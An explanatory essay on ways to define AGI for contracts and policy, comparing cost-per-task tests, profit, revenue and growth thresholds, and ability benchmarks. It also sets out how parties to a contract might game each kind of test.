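AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, 2.5 times the $4 and $20 it charged for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (Popular AI, *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026). At the launch, Greg Brockman argued that pricing by the token no longer makes sense and said, "What you actually want… is the price per task" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, 2026).

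The formula supports him, because *a* depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price of each, and a more expensive attempt can be worth paying for if it succeeds more often. OpenAI's evidence was that Astra beat Sol at about 57 percent lower estimated cost per task. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud spending, notes that this figure comes from a single coding benchmark, DeepSWE. Since Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token, the saving implies that it used about a sixth as many tokens as Sol. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found a smaller advantage on its own coding index. In the results Willison quotes, the two models cost about the same at their highest settings, and Astra scored two points higher. The saving evidently depends on the tasks and the settings.

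Brockman's price per task still leaves out most of *v*. Automated tests can check much of a coding benchmark at almost no cost, but a person has to read a contract to check it. OpenAI is also exploring charging by results, according to 杨's article *性能追平却逆势提价2.5倍* in the Chinese financial press. This would move the cost of failed attempts from the customer to OpenAI, but the customer would still have to check the failures, and both would have to agree on what counts as a completed task.

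### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the economy around the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. In their model, the cost of automation falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification is

*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the wage of the expert who checks the work, *t* is the time before anyone can see whether the work was good, and *S* is the expert's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code doesn't compile, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Experience helps an expert spot problems sooner. It also raises her wage, so the best checker may not be the cheapest.

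A task passes the first test if AI can do it for less than a person's wage, and the second if verification costs less than the firm is willing to pay for it. Catalini and colleagues name the four possible combinations of results.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **AI costs less than the wage** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **AI costs more than the wage** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

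A definition of AGI that ignores checking counts the whole top row as work that AI does more cheaply. Including the cost of checking excludes the runaway risk zone, but Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI there anyway, without checking it, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk. If they are right, a test that includes the cost of careful checking would lag behind job losses. In the example with $150 of checking, people would still count as cheaper even while firms skipped the check and paid $20 for work that was wrong half the time.

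The model is theoretical and gives no estimate of how much work falls into each zone. Its main conclusion, that verification will hold back the economy as AI improves, depends on people still having to do the checking. Software already does some checking, such as running tests on code, but Catalini and colleagues reclassify any check that software can do as ordinary production, so the checking that remains is slow and human partly by definition. Their better argument against using AI to check AI is that the two systems may share blind spots. The check is then cheap but unreliable, and the cost of missed errors replaces the cost of checking.

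### Early estimates from computer vision

Svanberg and colleagues made the best-known attempt to apply a cost test to real work, though it is now dated. They identified 414 vision tasks in American businesses, such as inspecting products or reading medical scans. They asked people familiar with the tasks how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building one, and compared that with the wages a firm would save. Only 23 percent of the wages paid for vision tasks were for work worth automating. Because vision tasks accounted for only 1.6 percent of all wages in these businesses, the work worth automating accounted for 0.4 percent.

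The result held when any single cost assumption changed, with the share rising to 33 percent at most. Even with free data and computing and a small engineering team, the share reached only 49 percent. Many tasks take up so little of any one firm's time that almost no custom system could pay for itself. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes this as the cost of "last mile" customisation, the work of fitting a general technology to each business.

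The estimate depended most on the assumption that each firm builds its own system. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, used a new model in which firms can also automate part of a task. It found that work accounting for 10.8 percent of the wages for vision tasks was worth automating if every firm built its own system, 96.7 percent if firms in the same narrow industry shared one, and 99.6 percent, an upper bound, if the whole economy did. The same technology at the same wages could therefore pass or fail almost any threshold depending on how many firms share its cost, and providers now sell general-purpose models to millions of customers.

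Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest choice in the long run, because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first. This fits tasks such as identifying animals, where a zoologist may have to distinguish more than 250 kinds. Their totals support the conclusion less well. Most of the savings come from partial automation when each firm builds its own system, but full automation accounts for most of them (95.8 of the 99.6 percent) when the whole economy shares one.

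Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the older figure of 23 percent to estimate AI's effect on growth. He multiplied the share of the economy that AI would affect by the average cost saving on the affected tasks. To get the share, he multiplied the roughly 20 percent of tasks exposed to AI, from Eloundou and colleagues, by the 23 percent of exposed tasks worth automating. The share came to 4.6 percent, and the estimated productivity gain was about 0.7 percent over ten years.

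The two numbers shouldn't be combined, because the 20 percent refers mainly to language models, which firms can rent, while the 23 percent refers to vision systems that each firm pays to develop. Acemoglu's estimate is proportional to the second number, so replacing it with 99.6 percent would more than quadruple the result. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects more broadly that he claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. His method remains useful for adding up savings on existing tasks, but his estimate is no longer a good guide to what AI can do cheaply.

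### Hard cases

Suppose an AI system finds flaws in a bank's software that no expert would find, but charges $5,000 for a review where an expert charges $3,000. It fails the cost test despite outperforming every expert. The bank might still buy the AI's review if finding the extra flaws is worth more than $2,000. It would be fairer to compare the AI's price with what the bank would have to pay people for an equally good review. If no number of experts could produce one, people can't do the task at any price, so the AI passes whatever it charges. Cost matters much less for safety, because a criminal who expects to steal millions will pay $5,000. Some companies' safety frameworks still include cost conditions.

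Wages differ between countries, so an AI system can be cheaper than people in one country and more expensive in another. In the example with $30 of checking, the AI costs $100 per completed task and the person $300. Where wages are a tenth as high, the person costs $30 and checking costs $3, but an AI attempt still costs $20. The AI then costs $46 per completed task, which is more than the person. The two cost the same when wages are one-sixth of the original. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) handles this by assessing each task separately in each country and including "effective cost" in its measure of exposure. A definition of AGI has to name the country and specify whether a firm in a rich country must compare the AI with its own staff or with the cheapest person abroad who could do the work remotely.

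Falling prices can make a model qualify without any change to the model. Suppose an attempt costs $120, checking it costs $60 and the AI succeeds half the time, so that a completed task costs $360. If the provider cuts the price of an attempt to $80, a completed task costs $280, and the AI becomes cheaper than a person who charges $300. Such cuts are plausible. Fortune (2026) reports, using data from the payments company Ramp, that the average price American businesses pay per token is falling fast, even though OpenAI charged more for its newest model. The AI can also stop qualifying if competition from AI pushes the person's price down to $270. It is reasonable for the result to change with prices in a forecast of who will do the work, but a contract that transfers rights permanently should specify whether passing once is enough and for how long the AI has to stay cheaper.

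### How to game a cost test

Someone who wants AI to pass can change the result without improving the AI. The table uses the same system, before its price cut.

| Method | Cost of the AI per completed task | Cost of the person | AI cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full count | ($120 + $60) / 0.5 = $360 | $300 | No |
| Sell each attempt at a loss, for $80 | ($80 + $60) / 0.5 = $280 | $300 | Yes |
| Leave out checking | $120 / 0.5 = $240 | $300 | Yes |
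| Compare with a senior specialist | ($120 + $60) / 0.5 = $360 | $450 | Yes |

A customer cannot easily tell a subsidised price from one that fell because the technology improved. The contract could instead use the provider's running cost, certified by an auditor, though the provider would still have some freedom to decide how quickly to depreciate its chips and how much of their cost to assign to training. Alternatively, the contract could count a price only if any customer could have bought large volumes at that price for a full year.

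To stop a party from leaving out the cost of checking the AI's work, the contract can set a maximum error rate and have an independent party record the hours of checking needed to meet it. For the cost of human work, official wage data for the typical worker in the occupation are safer than a quote from a firm that one party has chosen. Wages alone understate what an employer pays, so Svanberg and colleagues multiply them by about 1.45 to cover other labour costs. A party that wanted the AI to fail could leave out this adjustment.

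A developer that would lose rights once its system qualifies as AGI can delay that even more simply by raising the price. At $100 or more per attempt, the system in the table never becomes cheaper than a person who costs $300, however little it costs to run. A test based on the developer's own price therefore lets the developer decide when its system qualifies.

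## Profit, revenue and growth as signs of AGI

Tests of ability and cost lead the parties to a contract to argue about samples, graders and hours of checking. A financial threshold, such as Microsoft and OpenAI's reported $100 billion, avoids most of these disputes. Companies already keep audited accounts under rules written for other purposes, and it is easy to check whether a figure in those accounts exceeds the threshold.

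Other industries came to prefer conditions like this after expensive disputes. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* gives the example of catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass the risk of a disaster to investors. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bond covered. Drafters have since moved towards conditions that an instrument can record, such as wind speed at a named place. But the wind at the instrument can be much stronger than the wind at the insured houses. Money thresholds have a similar weakness, because accurate accounts can still be a poor guide to what an AI system can do.

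### One AI, several results

Revenue is what customers pay a company, and profit is what the company keeps after its costs. Economic growth is an increase in an economy's total output, regardless of who benefits.

Suppose AI takes over work for which employers used to pay $1 trillion a year in wages, and the AI costs its developers $200 billion a year to provide. The total saving is $800 billion. If several developers sell equally good systems, competition might hold their combined sales to $204 billion. They would make only $4 billion in profit, and their customers would keep the other $796 billion. A monopolist with the same AI might charge $900 billion and make $700 billion in profit. With a profit threshold of $100 billion, the same AI would count as AGI if a monopolist sold it but not if competitors did.

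Revenue is a better guide here, since customers pay at least $204 billion either way, but it also falls when competition lowers prices. The change would barely show up in growth. A saving of $800 billion is 0.8 percent of a world economy of about $100 trillion, and output rises by that much only if the displaced workers find equally productive work.

A company can also make a large profit without replacing much work. An advertising business might earn $100 billion from AI that picks an advert for each visitor to a web page, a job people were never paid to do. Limiting the threshold to profit "from AI" wouldn't exclude this case, because the profit does come from AI.

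### Anthropic's accounts in 2026

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published quarterly results in 2026 when it applied to list its shares. The figures in the table come from two 2026 articles by Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* and the later *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
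|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | Loss of about $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | Profit of $974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million |

A condition requiring $15 billion in quarterly revenue would have been met for the first time in the third quarter. One requiring any operating profit would have been met in the second quarter but not in the third.

The return to a loss had little to do with Claude's capabilities. Anthropic blamed it mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power bought at short notice, which costs more than computing power under long contracts, and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Paying 12 percent less for the short-notice computing power would also have avoided the loss.

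The answer also depends on which profit the contract names. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic made an adjusted profit of 15 percent of revenue in the same quarter, excluding share-based pay and the donation charges. Its net loss, however, was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge recorded because its convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) had risen in value. Charges of this kind made up $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss over the first nine months of the year, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

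Amazon had the opposite result. It raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter, according to a company filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If a contract counted all AI-related profit, Amazon would have been halfway to $100 billion in three months without selling anything.

### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft proposed a test with a much smaller sum in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023). An AI system receives $100,000 and has to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. It would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. People could still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents. Suleyman thinks a pass would show "artificial capable intelligence", a stage before AGI at which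 AI could do much of a company's work with a small team of managers. The test could therefore detect that AI can run a business before many people lose their jobs to it.

"Make $1 million" could mean sales or profit. A system that bought $100,000 of goods, sold them at cost and did this ten times would have $1 million in sales and no profit. Suleyman's wording was clearer in January 2026, when he asked whether an AI agent could take $100,000 and "legally turn it into $1 million" (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*). But this version has no deadline, and at a return of 7 percent a year, $100,000 grows to $1 million in 34 years. That strengthens an objection from the technology site Hackaday that a simple investing program might pass while most people would fail.

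Even with a deadline, a system could pass by luck. A fair bet that pays ten times the stake succeeds one time in ten. If a developer ran 20 copies of a system and each placed a separate bet like this, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. A tester would therefore have to count the failed attempts too. The test also becomes harder as AI spreads, because thousands of systems looking for the same profitable products would compete the profits away. A better system could then fail a test that a worse one had passed a few years earlier.

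### Growth of 10 percent

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed a far more demanding standard in 2025. He told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Satya Nadella* that "the real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%", and called companies' own announcements of AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He also expected the industries that use AI to gain more from it than technology companies, which is a good reason to look at economic growth instead of developers' profits.

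The world economy grew by less than 0.1 percent a year for most of history and has grown by more than 2 percent a year since about 1800, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2 percent annual growth and in about seven years at 10 percent. Nadella also mentioned 7 percent, and 5 percent after inflation for developed countries, so a contract would have to specify a growth rate and whether it is adjusted for inflation.

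No single company could easily manipulate world growth, but growth depends on how fast firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. Suppose AI could eventually raise world output by 50 percent, on top of ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. If firms adopted it at a steady pace over five years, the economy would grow by more than 10 percent a year. If they took 20 years, it would grow by about 4 percent a year and never meet Nadella's benchmark, although AI would eventually add as much to output. A recovery from a war or a pandemic could also raise growth without AI. The benchmark would detect rapid, widespread economic gains, probably well after AI became able to produce them.

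### Transformative AI

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a term for AI's effect on the world that did not depend on how closely AI resembled a human mind. AI that was excellent at science but poor at most other things could qualify without being AGI.

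He also gives a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- AI could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that people later credit as the main cause of such a change.
- AI could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- An AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself be the main cause of such a change.

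The condition about jobs and wages is a cost-based definition with a fixed base year, so AI could meet it before firms had adopted the technology. The other two conditions refer to the cause of a historical change, which people might not agree on until decades later. Muehlhauser explains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that AI's impact could be more or less "locked in" before it happened. Anyone who waited for the effects to appear in economic statistics might then be too late to change the outcome.

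### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies make a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. The amount would depend on a company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of world output. The table shows the paper's illustrative rates, with dollar amounts for a world economy of $100 trillion.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket given away |
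|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $100 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $10 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2 trillion would give away nothing from the first $100 billion, $9 billion from the next $900 billion and $200 billion from the last $1 trillion, for a total of $209 billion, or about 10 percent of its profit. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything, and they found no company in history that had reached the 20 percent bracket.

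The brackets work like those of an income tax, so a company always keeps more if it earns more. If it instead had to give away 20 percent of its entire profit on reaching $1 trillion, earning one more dollar could cost it $200 billion, giving it a strong reason to stay just below that level. Measuring profit against world output keeps the threshold from becoming easier to reach as prices rise and the economy grows.

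O'Keefe and colleagues hoped the money could support people who lose their jobs to AI. But in the earlier example, where AI replaces $1 trillion of wages and competition leaves developers with $4 billion of profit, the developers would owe nothing. The clause helps displaced workers only if a few companies keep much of the gain, the situation O'Keefe and colleagues mainly had in mind. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) accept that taxing such profits might be better overall, but argue that companies could adopt the clause without waiting for new laws, and that the money could more easily reach people in other countries.

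A profit threshold fits the Windfall Clause because the clause commits a company to sharing its profits, so nobody has to infer from them that AI has reached some level of ability. A late trigger does little harm, because a company cannot share profits before it earns them. Revenue thresholds make sense for a similar reason in laws that spare small companies the cost of complying.

A money threshold is a poor choice for safety duties, since a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. Rijo reports that Anthropic, in the same filing that reported its third-quarter loss, warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. A safety duty that began only when the company made a profit would not have applied in that quarter.

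### Timing, affiliates and run rates

A company that expects a profit of $101 billion can stay below a $100 billion threshold by moving $2 billion of profitable sales from December to January. Using total profit over several years would make such short delays less useful. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that companies could keep profits low through unnecessary capital spending. They suggest market value as an alternative measure, since managers would upset shareholders by pushing it down. But a company could then owe money in a year when it made no profit, which could easily happen to a highly valued AI developer that is losing money.

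A developer could also license its model at cost to a sister company that had not signed the contract, so that the sister company made the profit. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by extending the promise to affiliates and requiring consolidated accounts, which treat a group of companies as one. Consolidation also removes sales between members of the group, which could otherwise inflate revenue. But it does not usually cover partners with minority stakes, such as Google and Amazon, which both own part of Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models.

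Revenue also depends on who counts as the seller. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). OpenAI records only the part it keeps on some partner sales. The choice changes revenue but not profit. In April 2026, an OpenAI executive called Anthropic's figures "inflated" in a memo covered by Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Gizmodo put the disputed amount at about $8 billion, and subtracting it would drop Anthropic's revenue from above OpenAI's to below it.

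That dispute was about a run rate, which is sales over a short recent period scaled up to a year. The table applies a hypothetical threshold of $25 billion in annual revenue to Anthropic in April 2026.

| Measure | Amount | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|
| Reported run rate | Over $30 billion | Yes |
| Run rate by OpenAI's estimate, without partners' cuts | About $22 billion | No |
| First-quarter revenue times four | $18.9 billion | No |
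| Revenue over the previous 12 months | $8.9 billion | No |

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the run rate turned out not to exaggerate its growth. But if sales had collapsed in May, a contract based on the run rate might already have transferred valuable rights. A contract based on how much profit a system *could* earn is even easier to manipulate, because it relies on a forecast, and the party that wants the threshold met may prepare it.

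The safest rule counts only completed years in audited accounts and specifies gross or net revenue, but it delays the trigger. Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months passed $25 billion between July and September 2026. Its interim accounts are unaudited, so under a contract that required audited figures for a full calendar year, this could not count until 2027.

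## AGI as performance on tests of ability

If AGI is defined by tests of ability, a developer can check whether a model qualifies before selling it, without waiting for audited accounts. But someone has to choose the tests, decide how to combine the results and set the score that counts as AGI. Researchers have made these choices in very different ways.

### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

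*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) rates AI systems separately on breadth and on performance compared with people. Breadth distinguishes narrow systems, which do one kind of task, from general systems, which do many, including learning new skills.

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
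| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman on this scale but narrow. "Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so lawyers would largely set the standard for drafting contracts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean "Competent AGI" but describes it as median human-level ability on most cognitive tasks. If that means the median of all adults, it is a much lower standard.

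Morris and colleagues separate ability from deployment, as OpenAI's Charter does, but they do not require autonomy. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent, because people may choose to keep a very capable system under close control. A system could therefore be an Expert AGI while serving only as a tool.

A contract could not use the levels as written, because they specify neither the tasks nor the pass mark. Morris and colleagues expect the pass mark to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since people's abilities are also uneven. A system that reached the median on 93 of 100 tasks would be a Competent AGI if the pass mark were 90 percent, but not if it were 95 percent. They also want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. This would stop developers from preparing for a fixed list, but it would let whoever adds the tasks change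 the result.

DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a usable test. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

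Burnell and colleagues do not say which profile would count as AGI. An obvious candidate is scoring above the human median in all ten faculties, but most people would fail that test. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. The real share is larger because people who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others.

Many of the necessary tests did not exist when the framework came out. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build new tests in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

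### Ten areas and one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, measure ability with a single score, where 100 percent represents a well-educated adult. The score covers ten areas worth 10 points each. They took these areas from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to go together in people. One version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones. The table shows their scores for two models that are now obsolete.

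| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 but still got zero for long-term memory storage, which includes tasks such as recalling a shopping list from an earlier conversation. A high total can hide such a gap, because a system with full marks in nine areas and zero in memory storage scores 90 percent, the same as a system with 9 out of 10 in every area. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the first system would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the score for every area.

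One alternative is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores (as fractions of full marks). A zero in any area makes the result zero. However, this measure is too sensitive to the first few points. If the system with nine perfect areas gained one point for memory storage, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 79 percent, while its ordinary total would rise from 90 to 91. A developer could easily aim for that one point. A minimum in each area, such as 8 points out of 10, is simpler and harder to exploit.

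The definition requires a score of 100 percent for AGI, so a system with a gap in any area does not qualify. But Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a full score represents mastery of every area, which is more than a university degree requires. Few graduates would reach it, so people who use the score will be tempted to treat 90 or 95 percent as close enough.

The score also depends on the weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics had counted for 20 percent each, with the other seven areas sharing the remaining 40 percent, GPT-5 would have scored 74 percent. If the three memory areas had counted for 20 percent each instead, it would have scored 44 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives sensorimotor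 skill half the weight in its measure of generality, so a system without that skill could score at most 50 percent. Aguilera Briones sees an advantage in taking the areas from a theory that AI developers can't revise, but notes that the weights and the rule for combining scores are still open to choice.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder to train a model for the exact questions, but two graders can give the same system different scores, so a contract would have to name the grader.

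### ARC-AGI

Many tests reward a system for what it already knows. The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In the original version, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, as the AGI Society describes it, the system enters an unfamiliar interactive environment without instructions in words. It has to explore, infer the goal, learn how the environment works and plan its actions. Testers can compare how many actions the system and people take, since someone who solves a puzzle in 20 moves has probably learned faster than someone who needs 500.

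ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, warns against treating a top score as proof of AGI. The benchmark measures one important ability in small, self-contained worlds. An AI could learn new puzzles quickly and still be unable to follow a film or remember what its user asked for last week. Hendrycks and colleagues place this kind of abstract reasoning within only one of their ten areas. A low score is more informative than a high one. If most people can work out a new game in a few minutes and a system can't, the system lacks an ability that almost any definition of "general" would include.

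### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposed a list of concrete achievements. It comes from a bet they made in 2024 about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film and summarise it without making anything up.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
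3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize with little or no human help.
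8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize with little or no human help.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage regard success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Three of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so a system must complete at least one of these to pass. Hardly any people could meet this standard. Yet a system could pass without being able to follow a film or learn a video game, provided it could do the other eight tasks.

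The tasks also differ in how easy they are to judge. A computer can check a formal proof, though someone still has to confirm that it proves the original theorem. Whether a book deserves a Pulitzer is a matter of taste, so the choice of judges could decide the bet. As with the Charter's plural "systems", it is also unclear whether a single system has to do all eight tasks.

The list leaves out physical skills. Marcus's earlier list of five tasks, which Morris and colleagues discuss, included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

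### What test scores can establish

Developers can run these tests before release, so a contract or law can require safeguards before the public gets access. Unlike profits and cost comparisons, the scores don't change with prices or competition.

Even when systems are tested before release, a threshold for AGI can be reached too late to catch a danger. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen might arrive before AGI. Such a system would score below 100 percent under their definition if it lacked even an unrelated ability, such as keeping a musical beat. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) therefore want policy to depend on specific dangerous skills, as companies' safety frameworks do.

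Another problem is saturation, when models score too high for a test to tell them apart. Leading models scored above 90 percent on the popular MMLU test, so *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Even for SimpleBench, which favours ordinary people by asking trick questions and questions about everyday situations, the makers have crossed out their claim that people outperform every tested model. The human average of 83.7 percent came from only nine people, and the model named in the crossed-out text, Claude Fable, scored 81.9 percent. If one of the nine had scored 17 points lower, the model would have been ahead.

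Saturation matters less when a test is used as a trigger than when it is used to rank systems. A driving test remains useful when nearly everyone passes it, provided that the pass mark still corresponds to safe driving. The more serious objection is that success on a test of ability may not carry over to work. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how each faculty relates to performance in real jobs. They recommend testing a system on the actual work before deploying it, and using cognitive tests to explain its failures.

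That is a good answer for a company choosing software, because it can run both kinds of test. It is less helpful in a contract that uses a test score as a proxy for the ability to do most paid work. A party could reasonably treat a low score in an essential area as evidence that a system is not AGI, but would need trials on real work before accepting a high score as evidence that the system is AGI.

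### Humanity's First Exam

An average can also hide occasional failures at tasks a system can usually do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers tested 18 models on them repeatedly. The table shows how much the results of the five best models depend on what counts as success.

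| What counts as success | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
| At least one right answer within a family | 100% |
| A right answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right answers every time, across repeated tries and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8% |

The best models could therefore do every kind of task in the exam, but not reliably. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. Reliability matters for work because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps in a job. If a system gets each step right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete four steps without a mistake about 89 percent of the time, but 20 steps only 54 percent of the time.

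Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once, so it does not show how often models fail at easy questions in general. People are inconsistent too, as Morris and colleagues point out, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A fair contract would require comparing the AI's consistency with that of people given the same repeated questions, because a standard of perfection could exclude every human worker.

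### How to game a test of ability

The simplest way to raise a score is to train the model on the test. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of questions of a certain kind, but its training data included half of the questions on the test, and it gets all of those right. It will score 80 percent. In general, if *s* is the share of new questions it can solve and *m* the share it has memorised, its score is

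*m* + (1 − *m*)*s*.

To check whether a model has memorised answers, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or writing similar ones. If the score then falls, say from 80 to 60 percent, the model had memorised answers. This check works less well if the developer trained the model on thousands of similar questions. Rewording will then make little difference to the score, because the model has learned to answer that type of question, though perhaps not to do much else.

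Keeping test questions secret helps, and Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of theirs. But if a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer may see the questions during the test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot at Google DeepMind that uses cryptographically secure environments. In principle, this setup could hide the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator.

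A developer can also choose which benchmarks to report. Good tests of attention, learning and social cognition are scarce, so a developer can report every test it ran and have an impressive list of results that covers none of these areas. Someone who wants the system to fail can assemble a test from questions it has already got wrong. The parties should therefore agree on the areas to test before anyone sees results, and treat an area without a good test as undecided instead of dropping it.

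The software around a model can affect its test score as much as the model itself. This software may store notes, call other programs or keep a record of earlier reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard software, but 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A developer can raise the score by using the best software and allowing many tries, or lower it by giving the model as little help as possible.

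Researchers disagree about whether to count results that a system achieves with aids such as search tools. Hendrycks and colleagues see some aids as hiding a weakness, as when a search tool makes up for unreliable memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge that a search tool can turn a test of memory into a test of searching, and they would at least give the same tools to the people the system is compared with.

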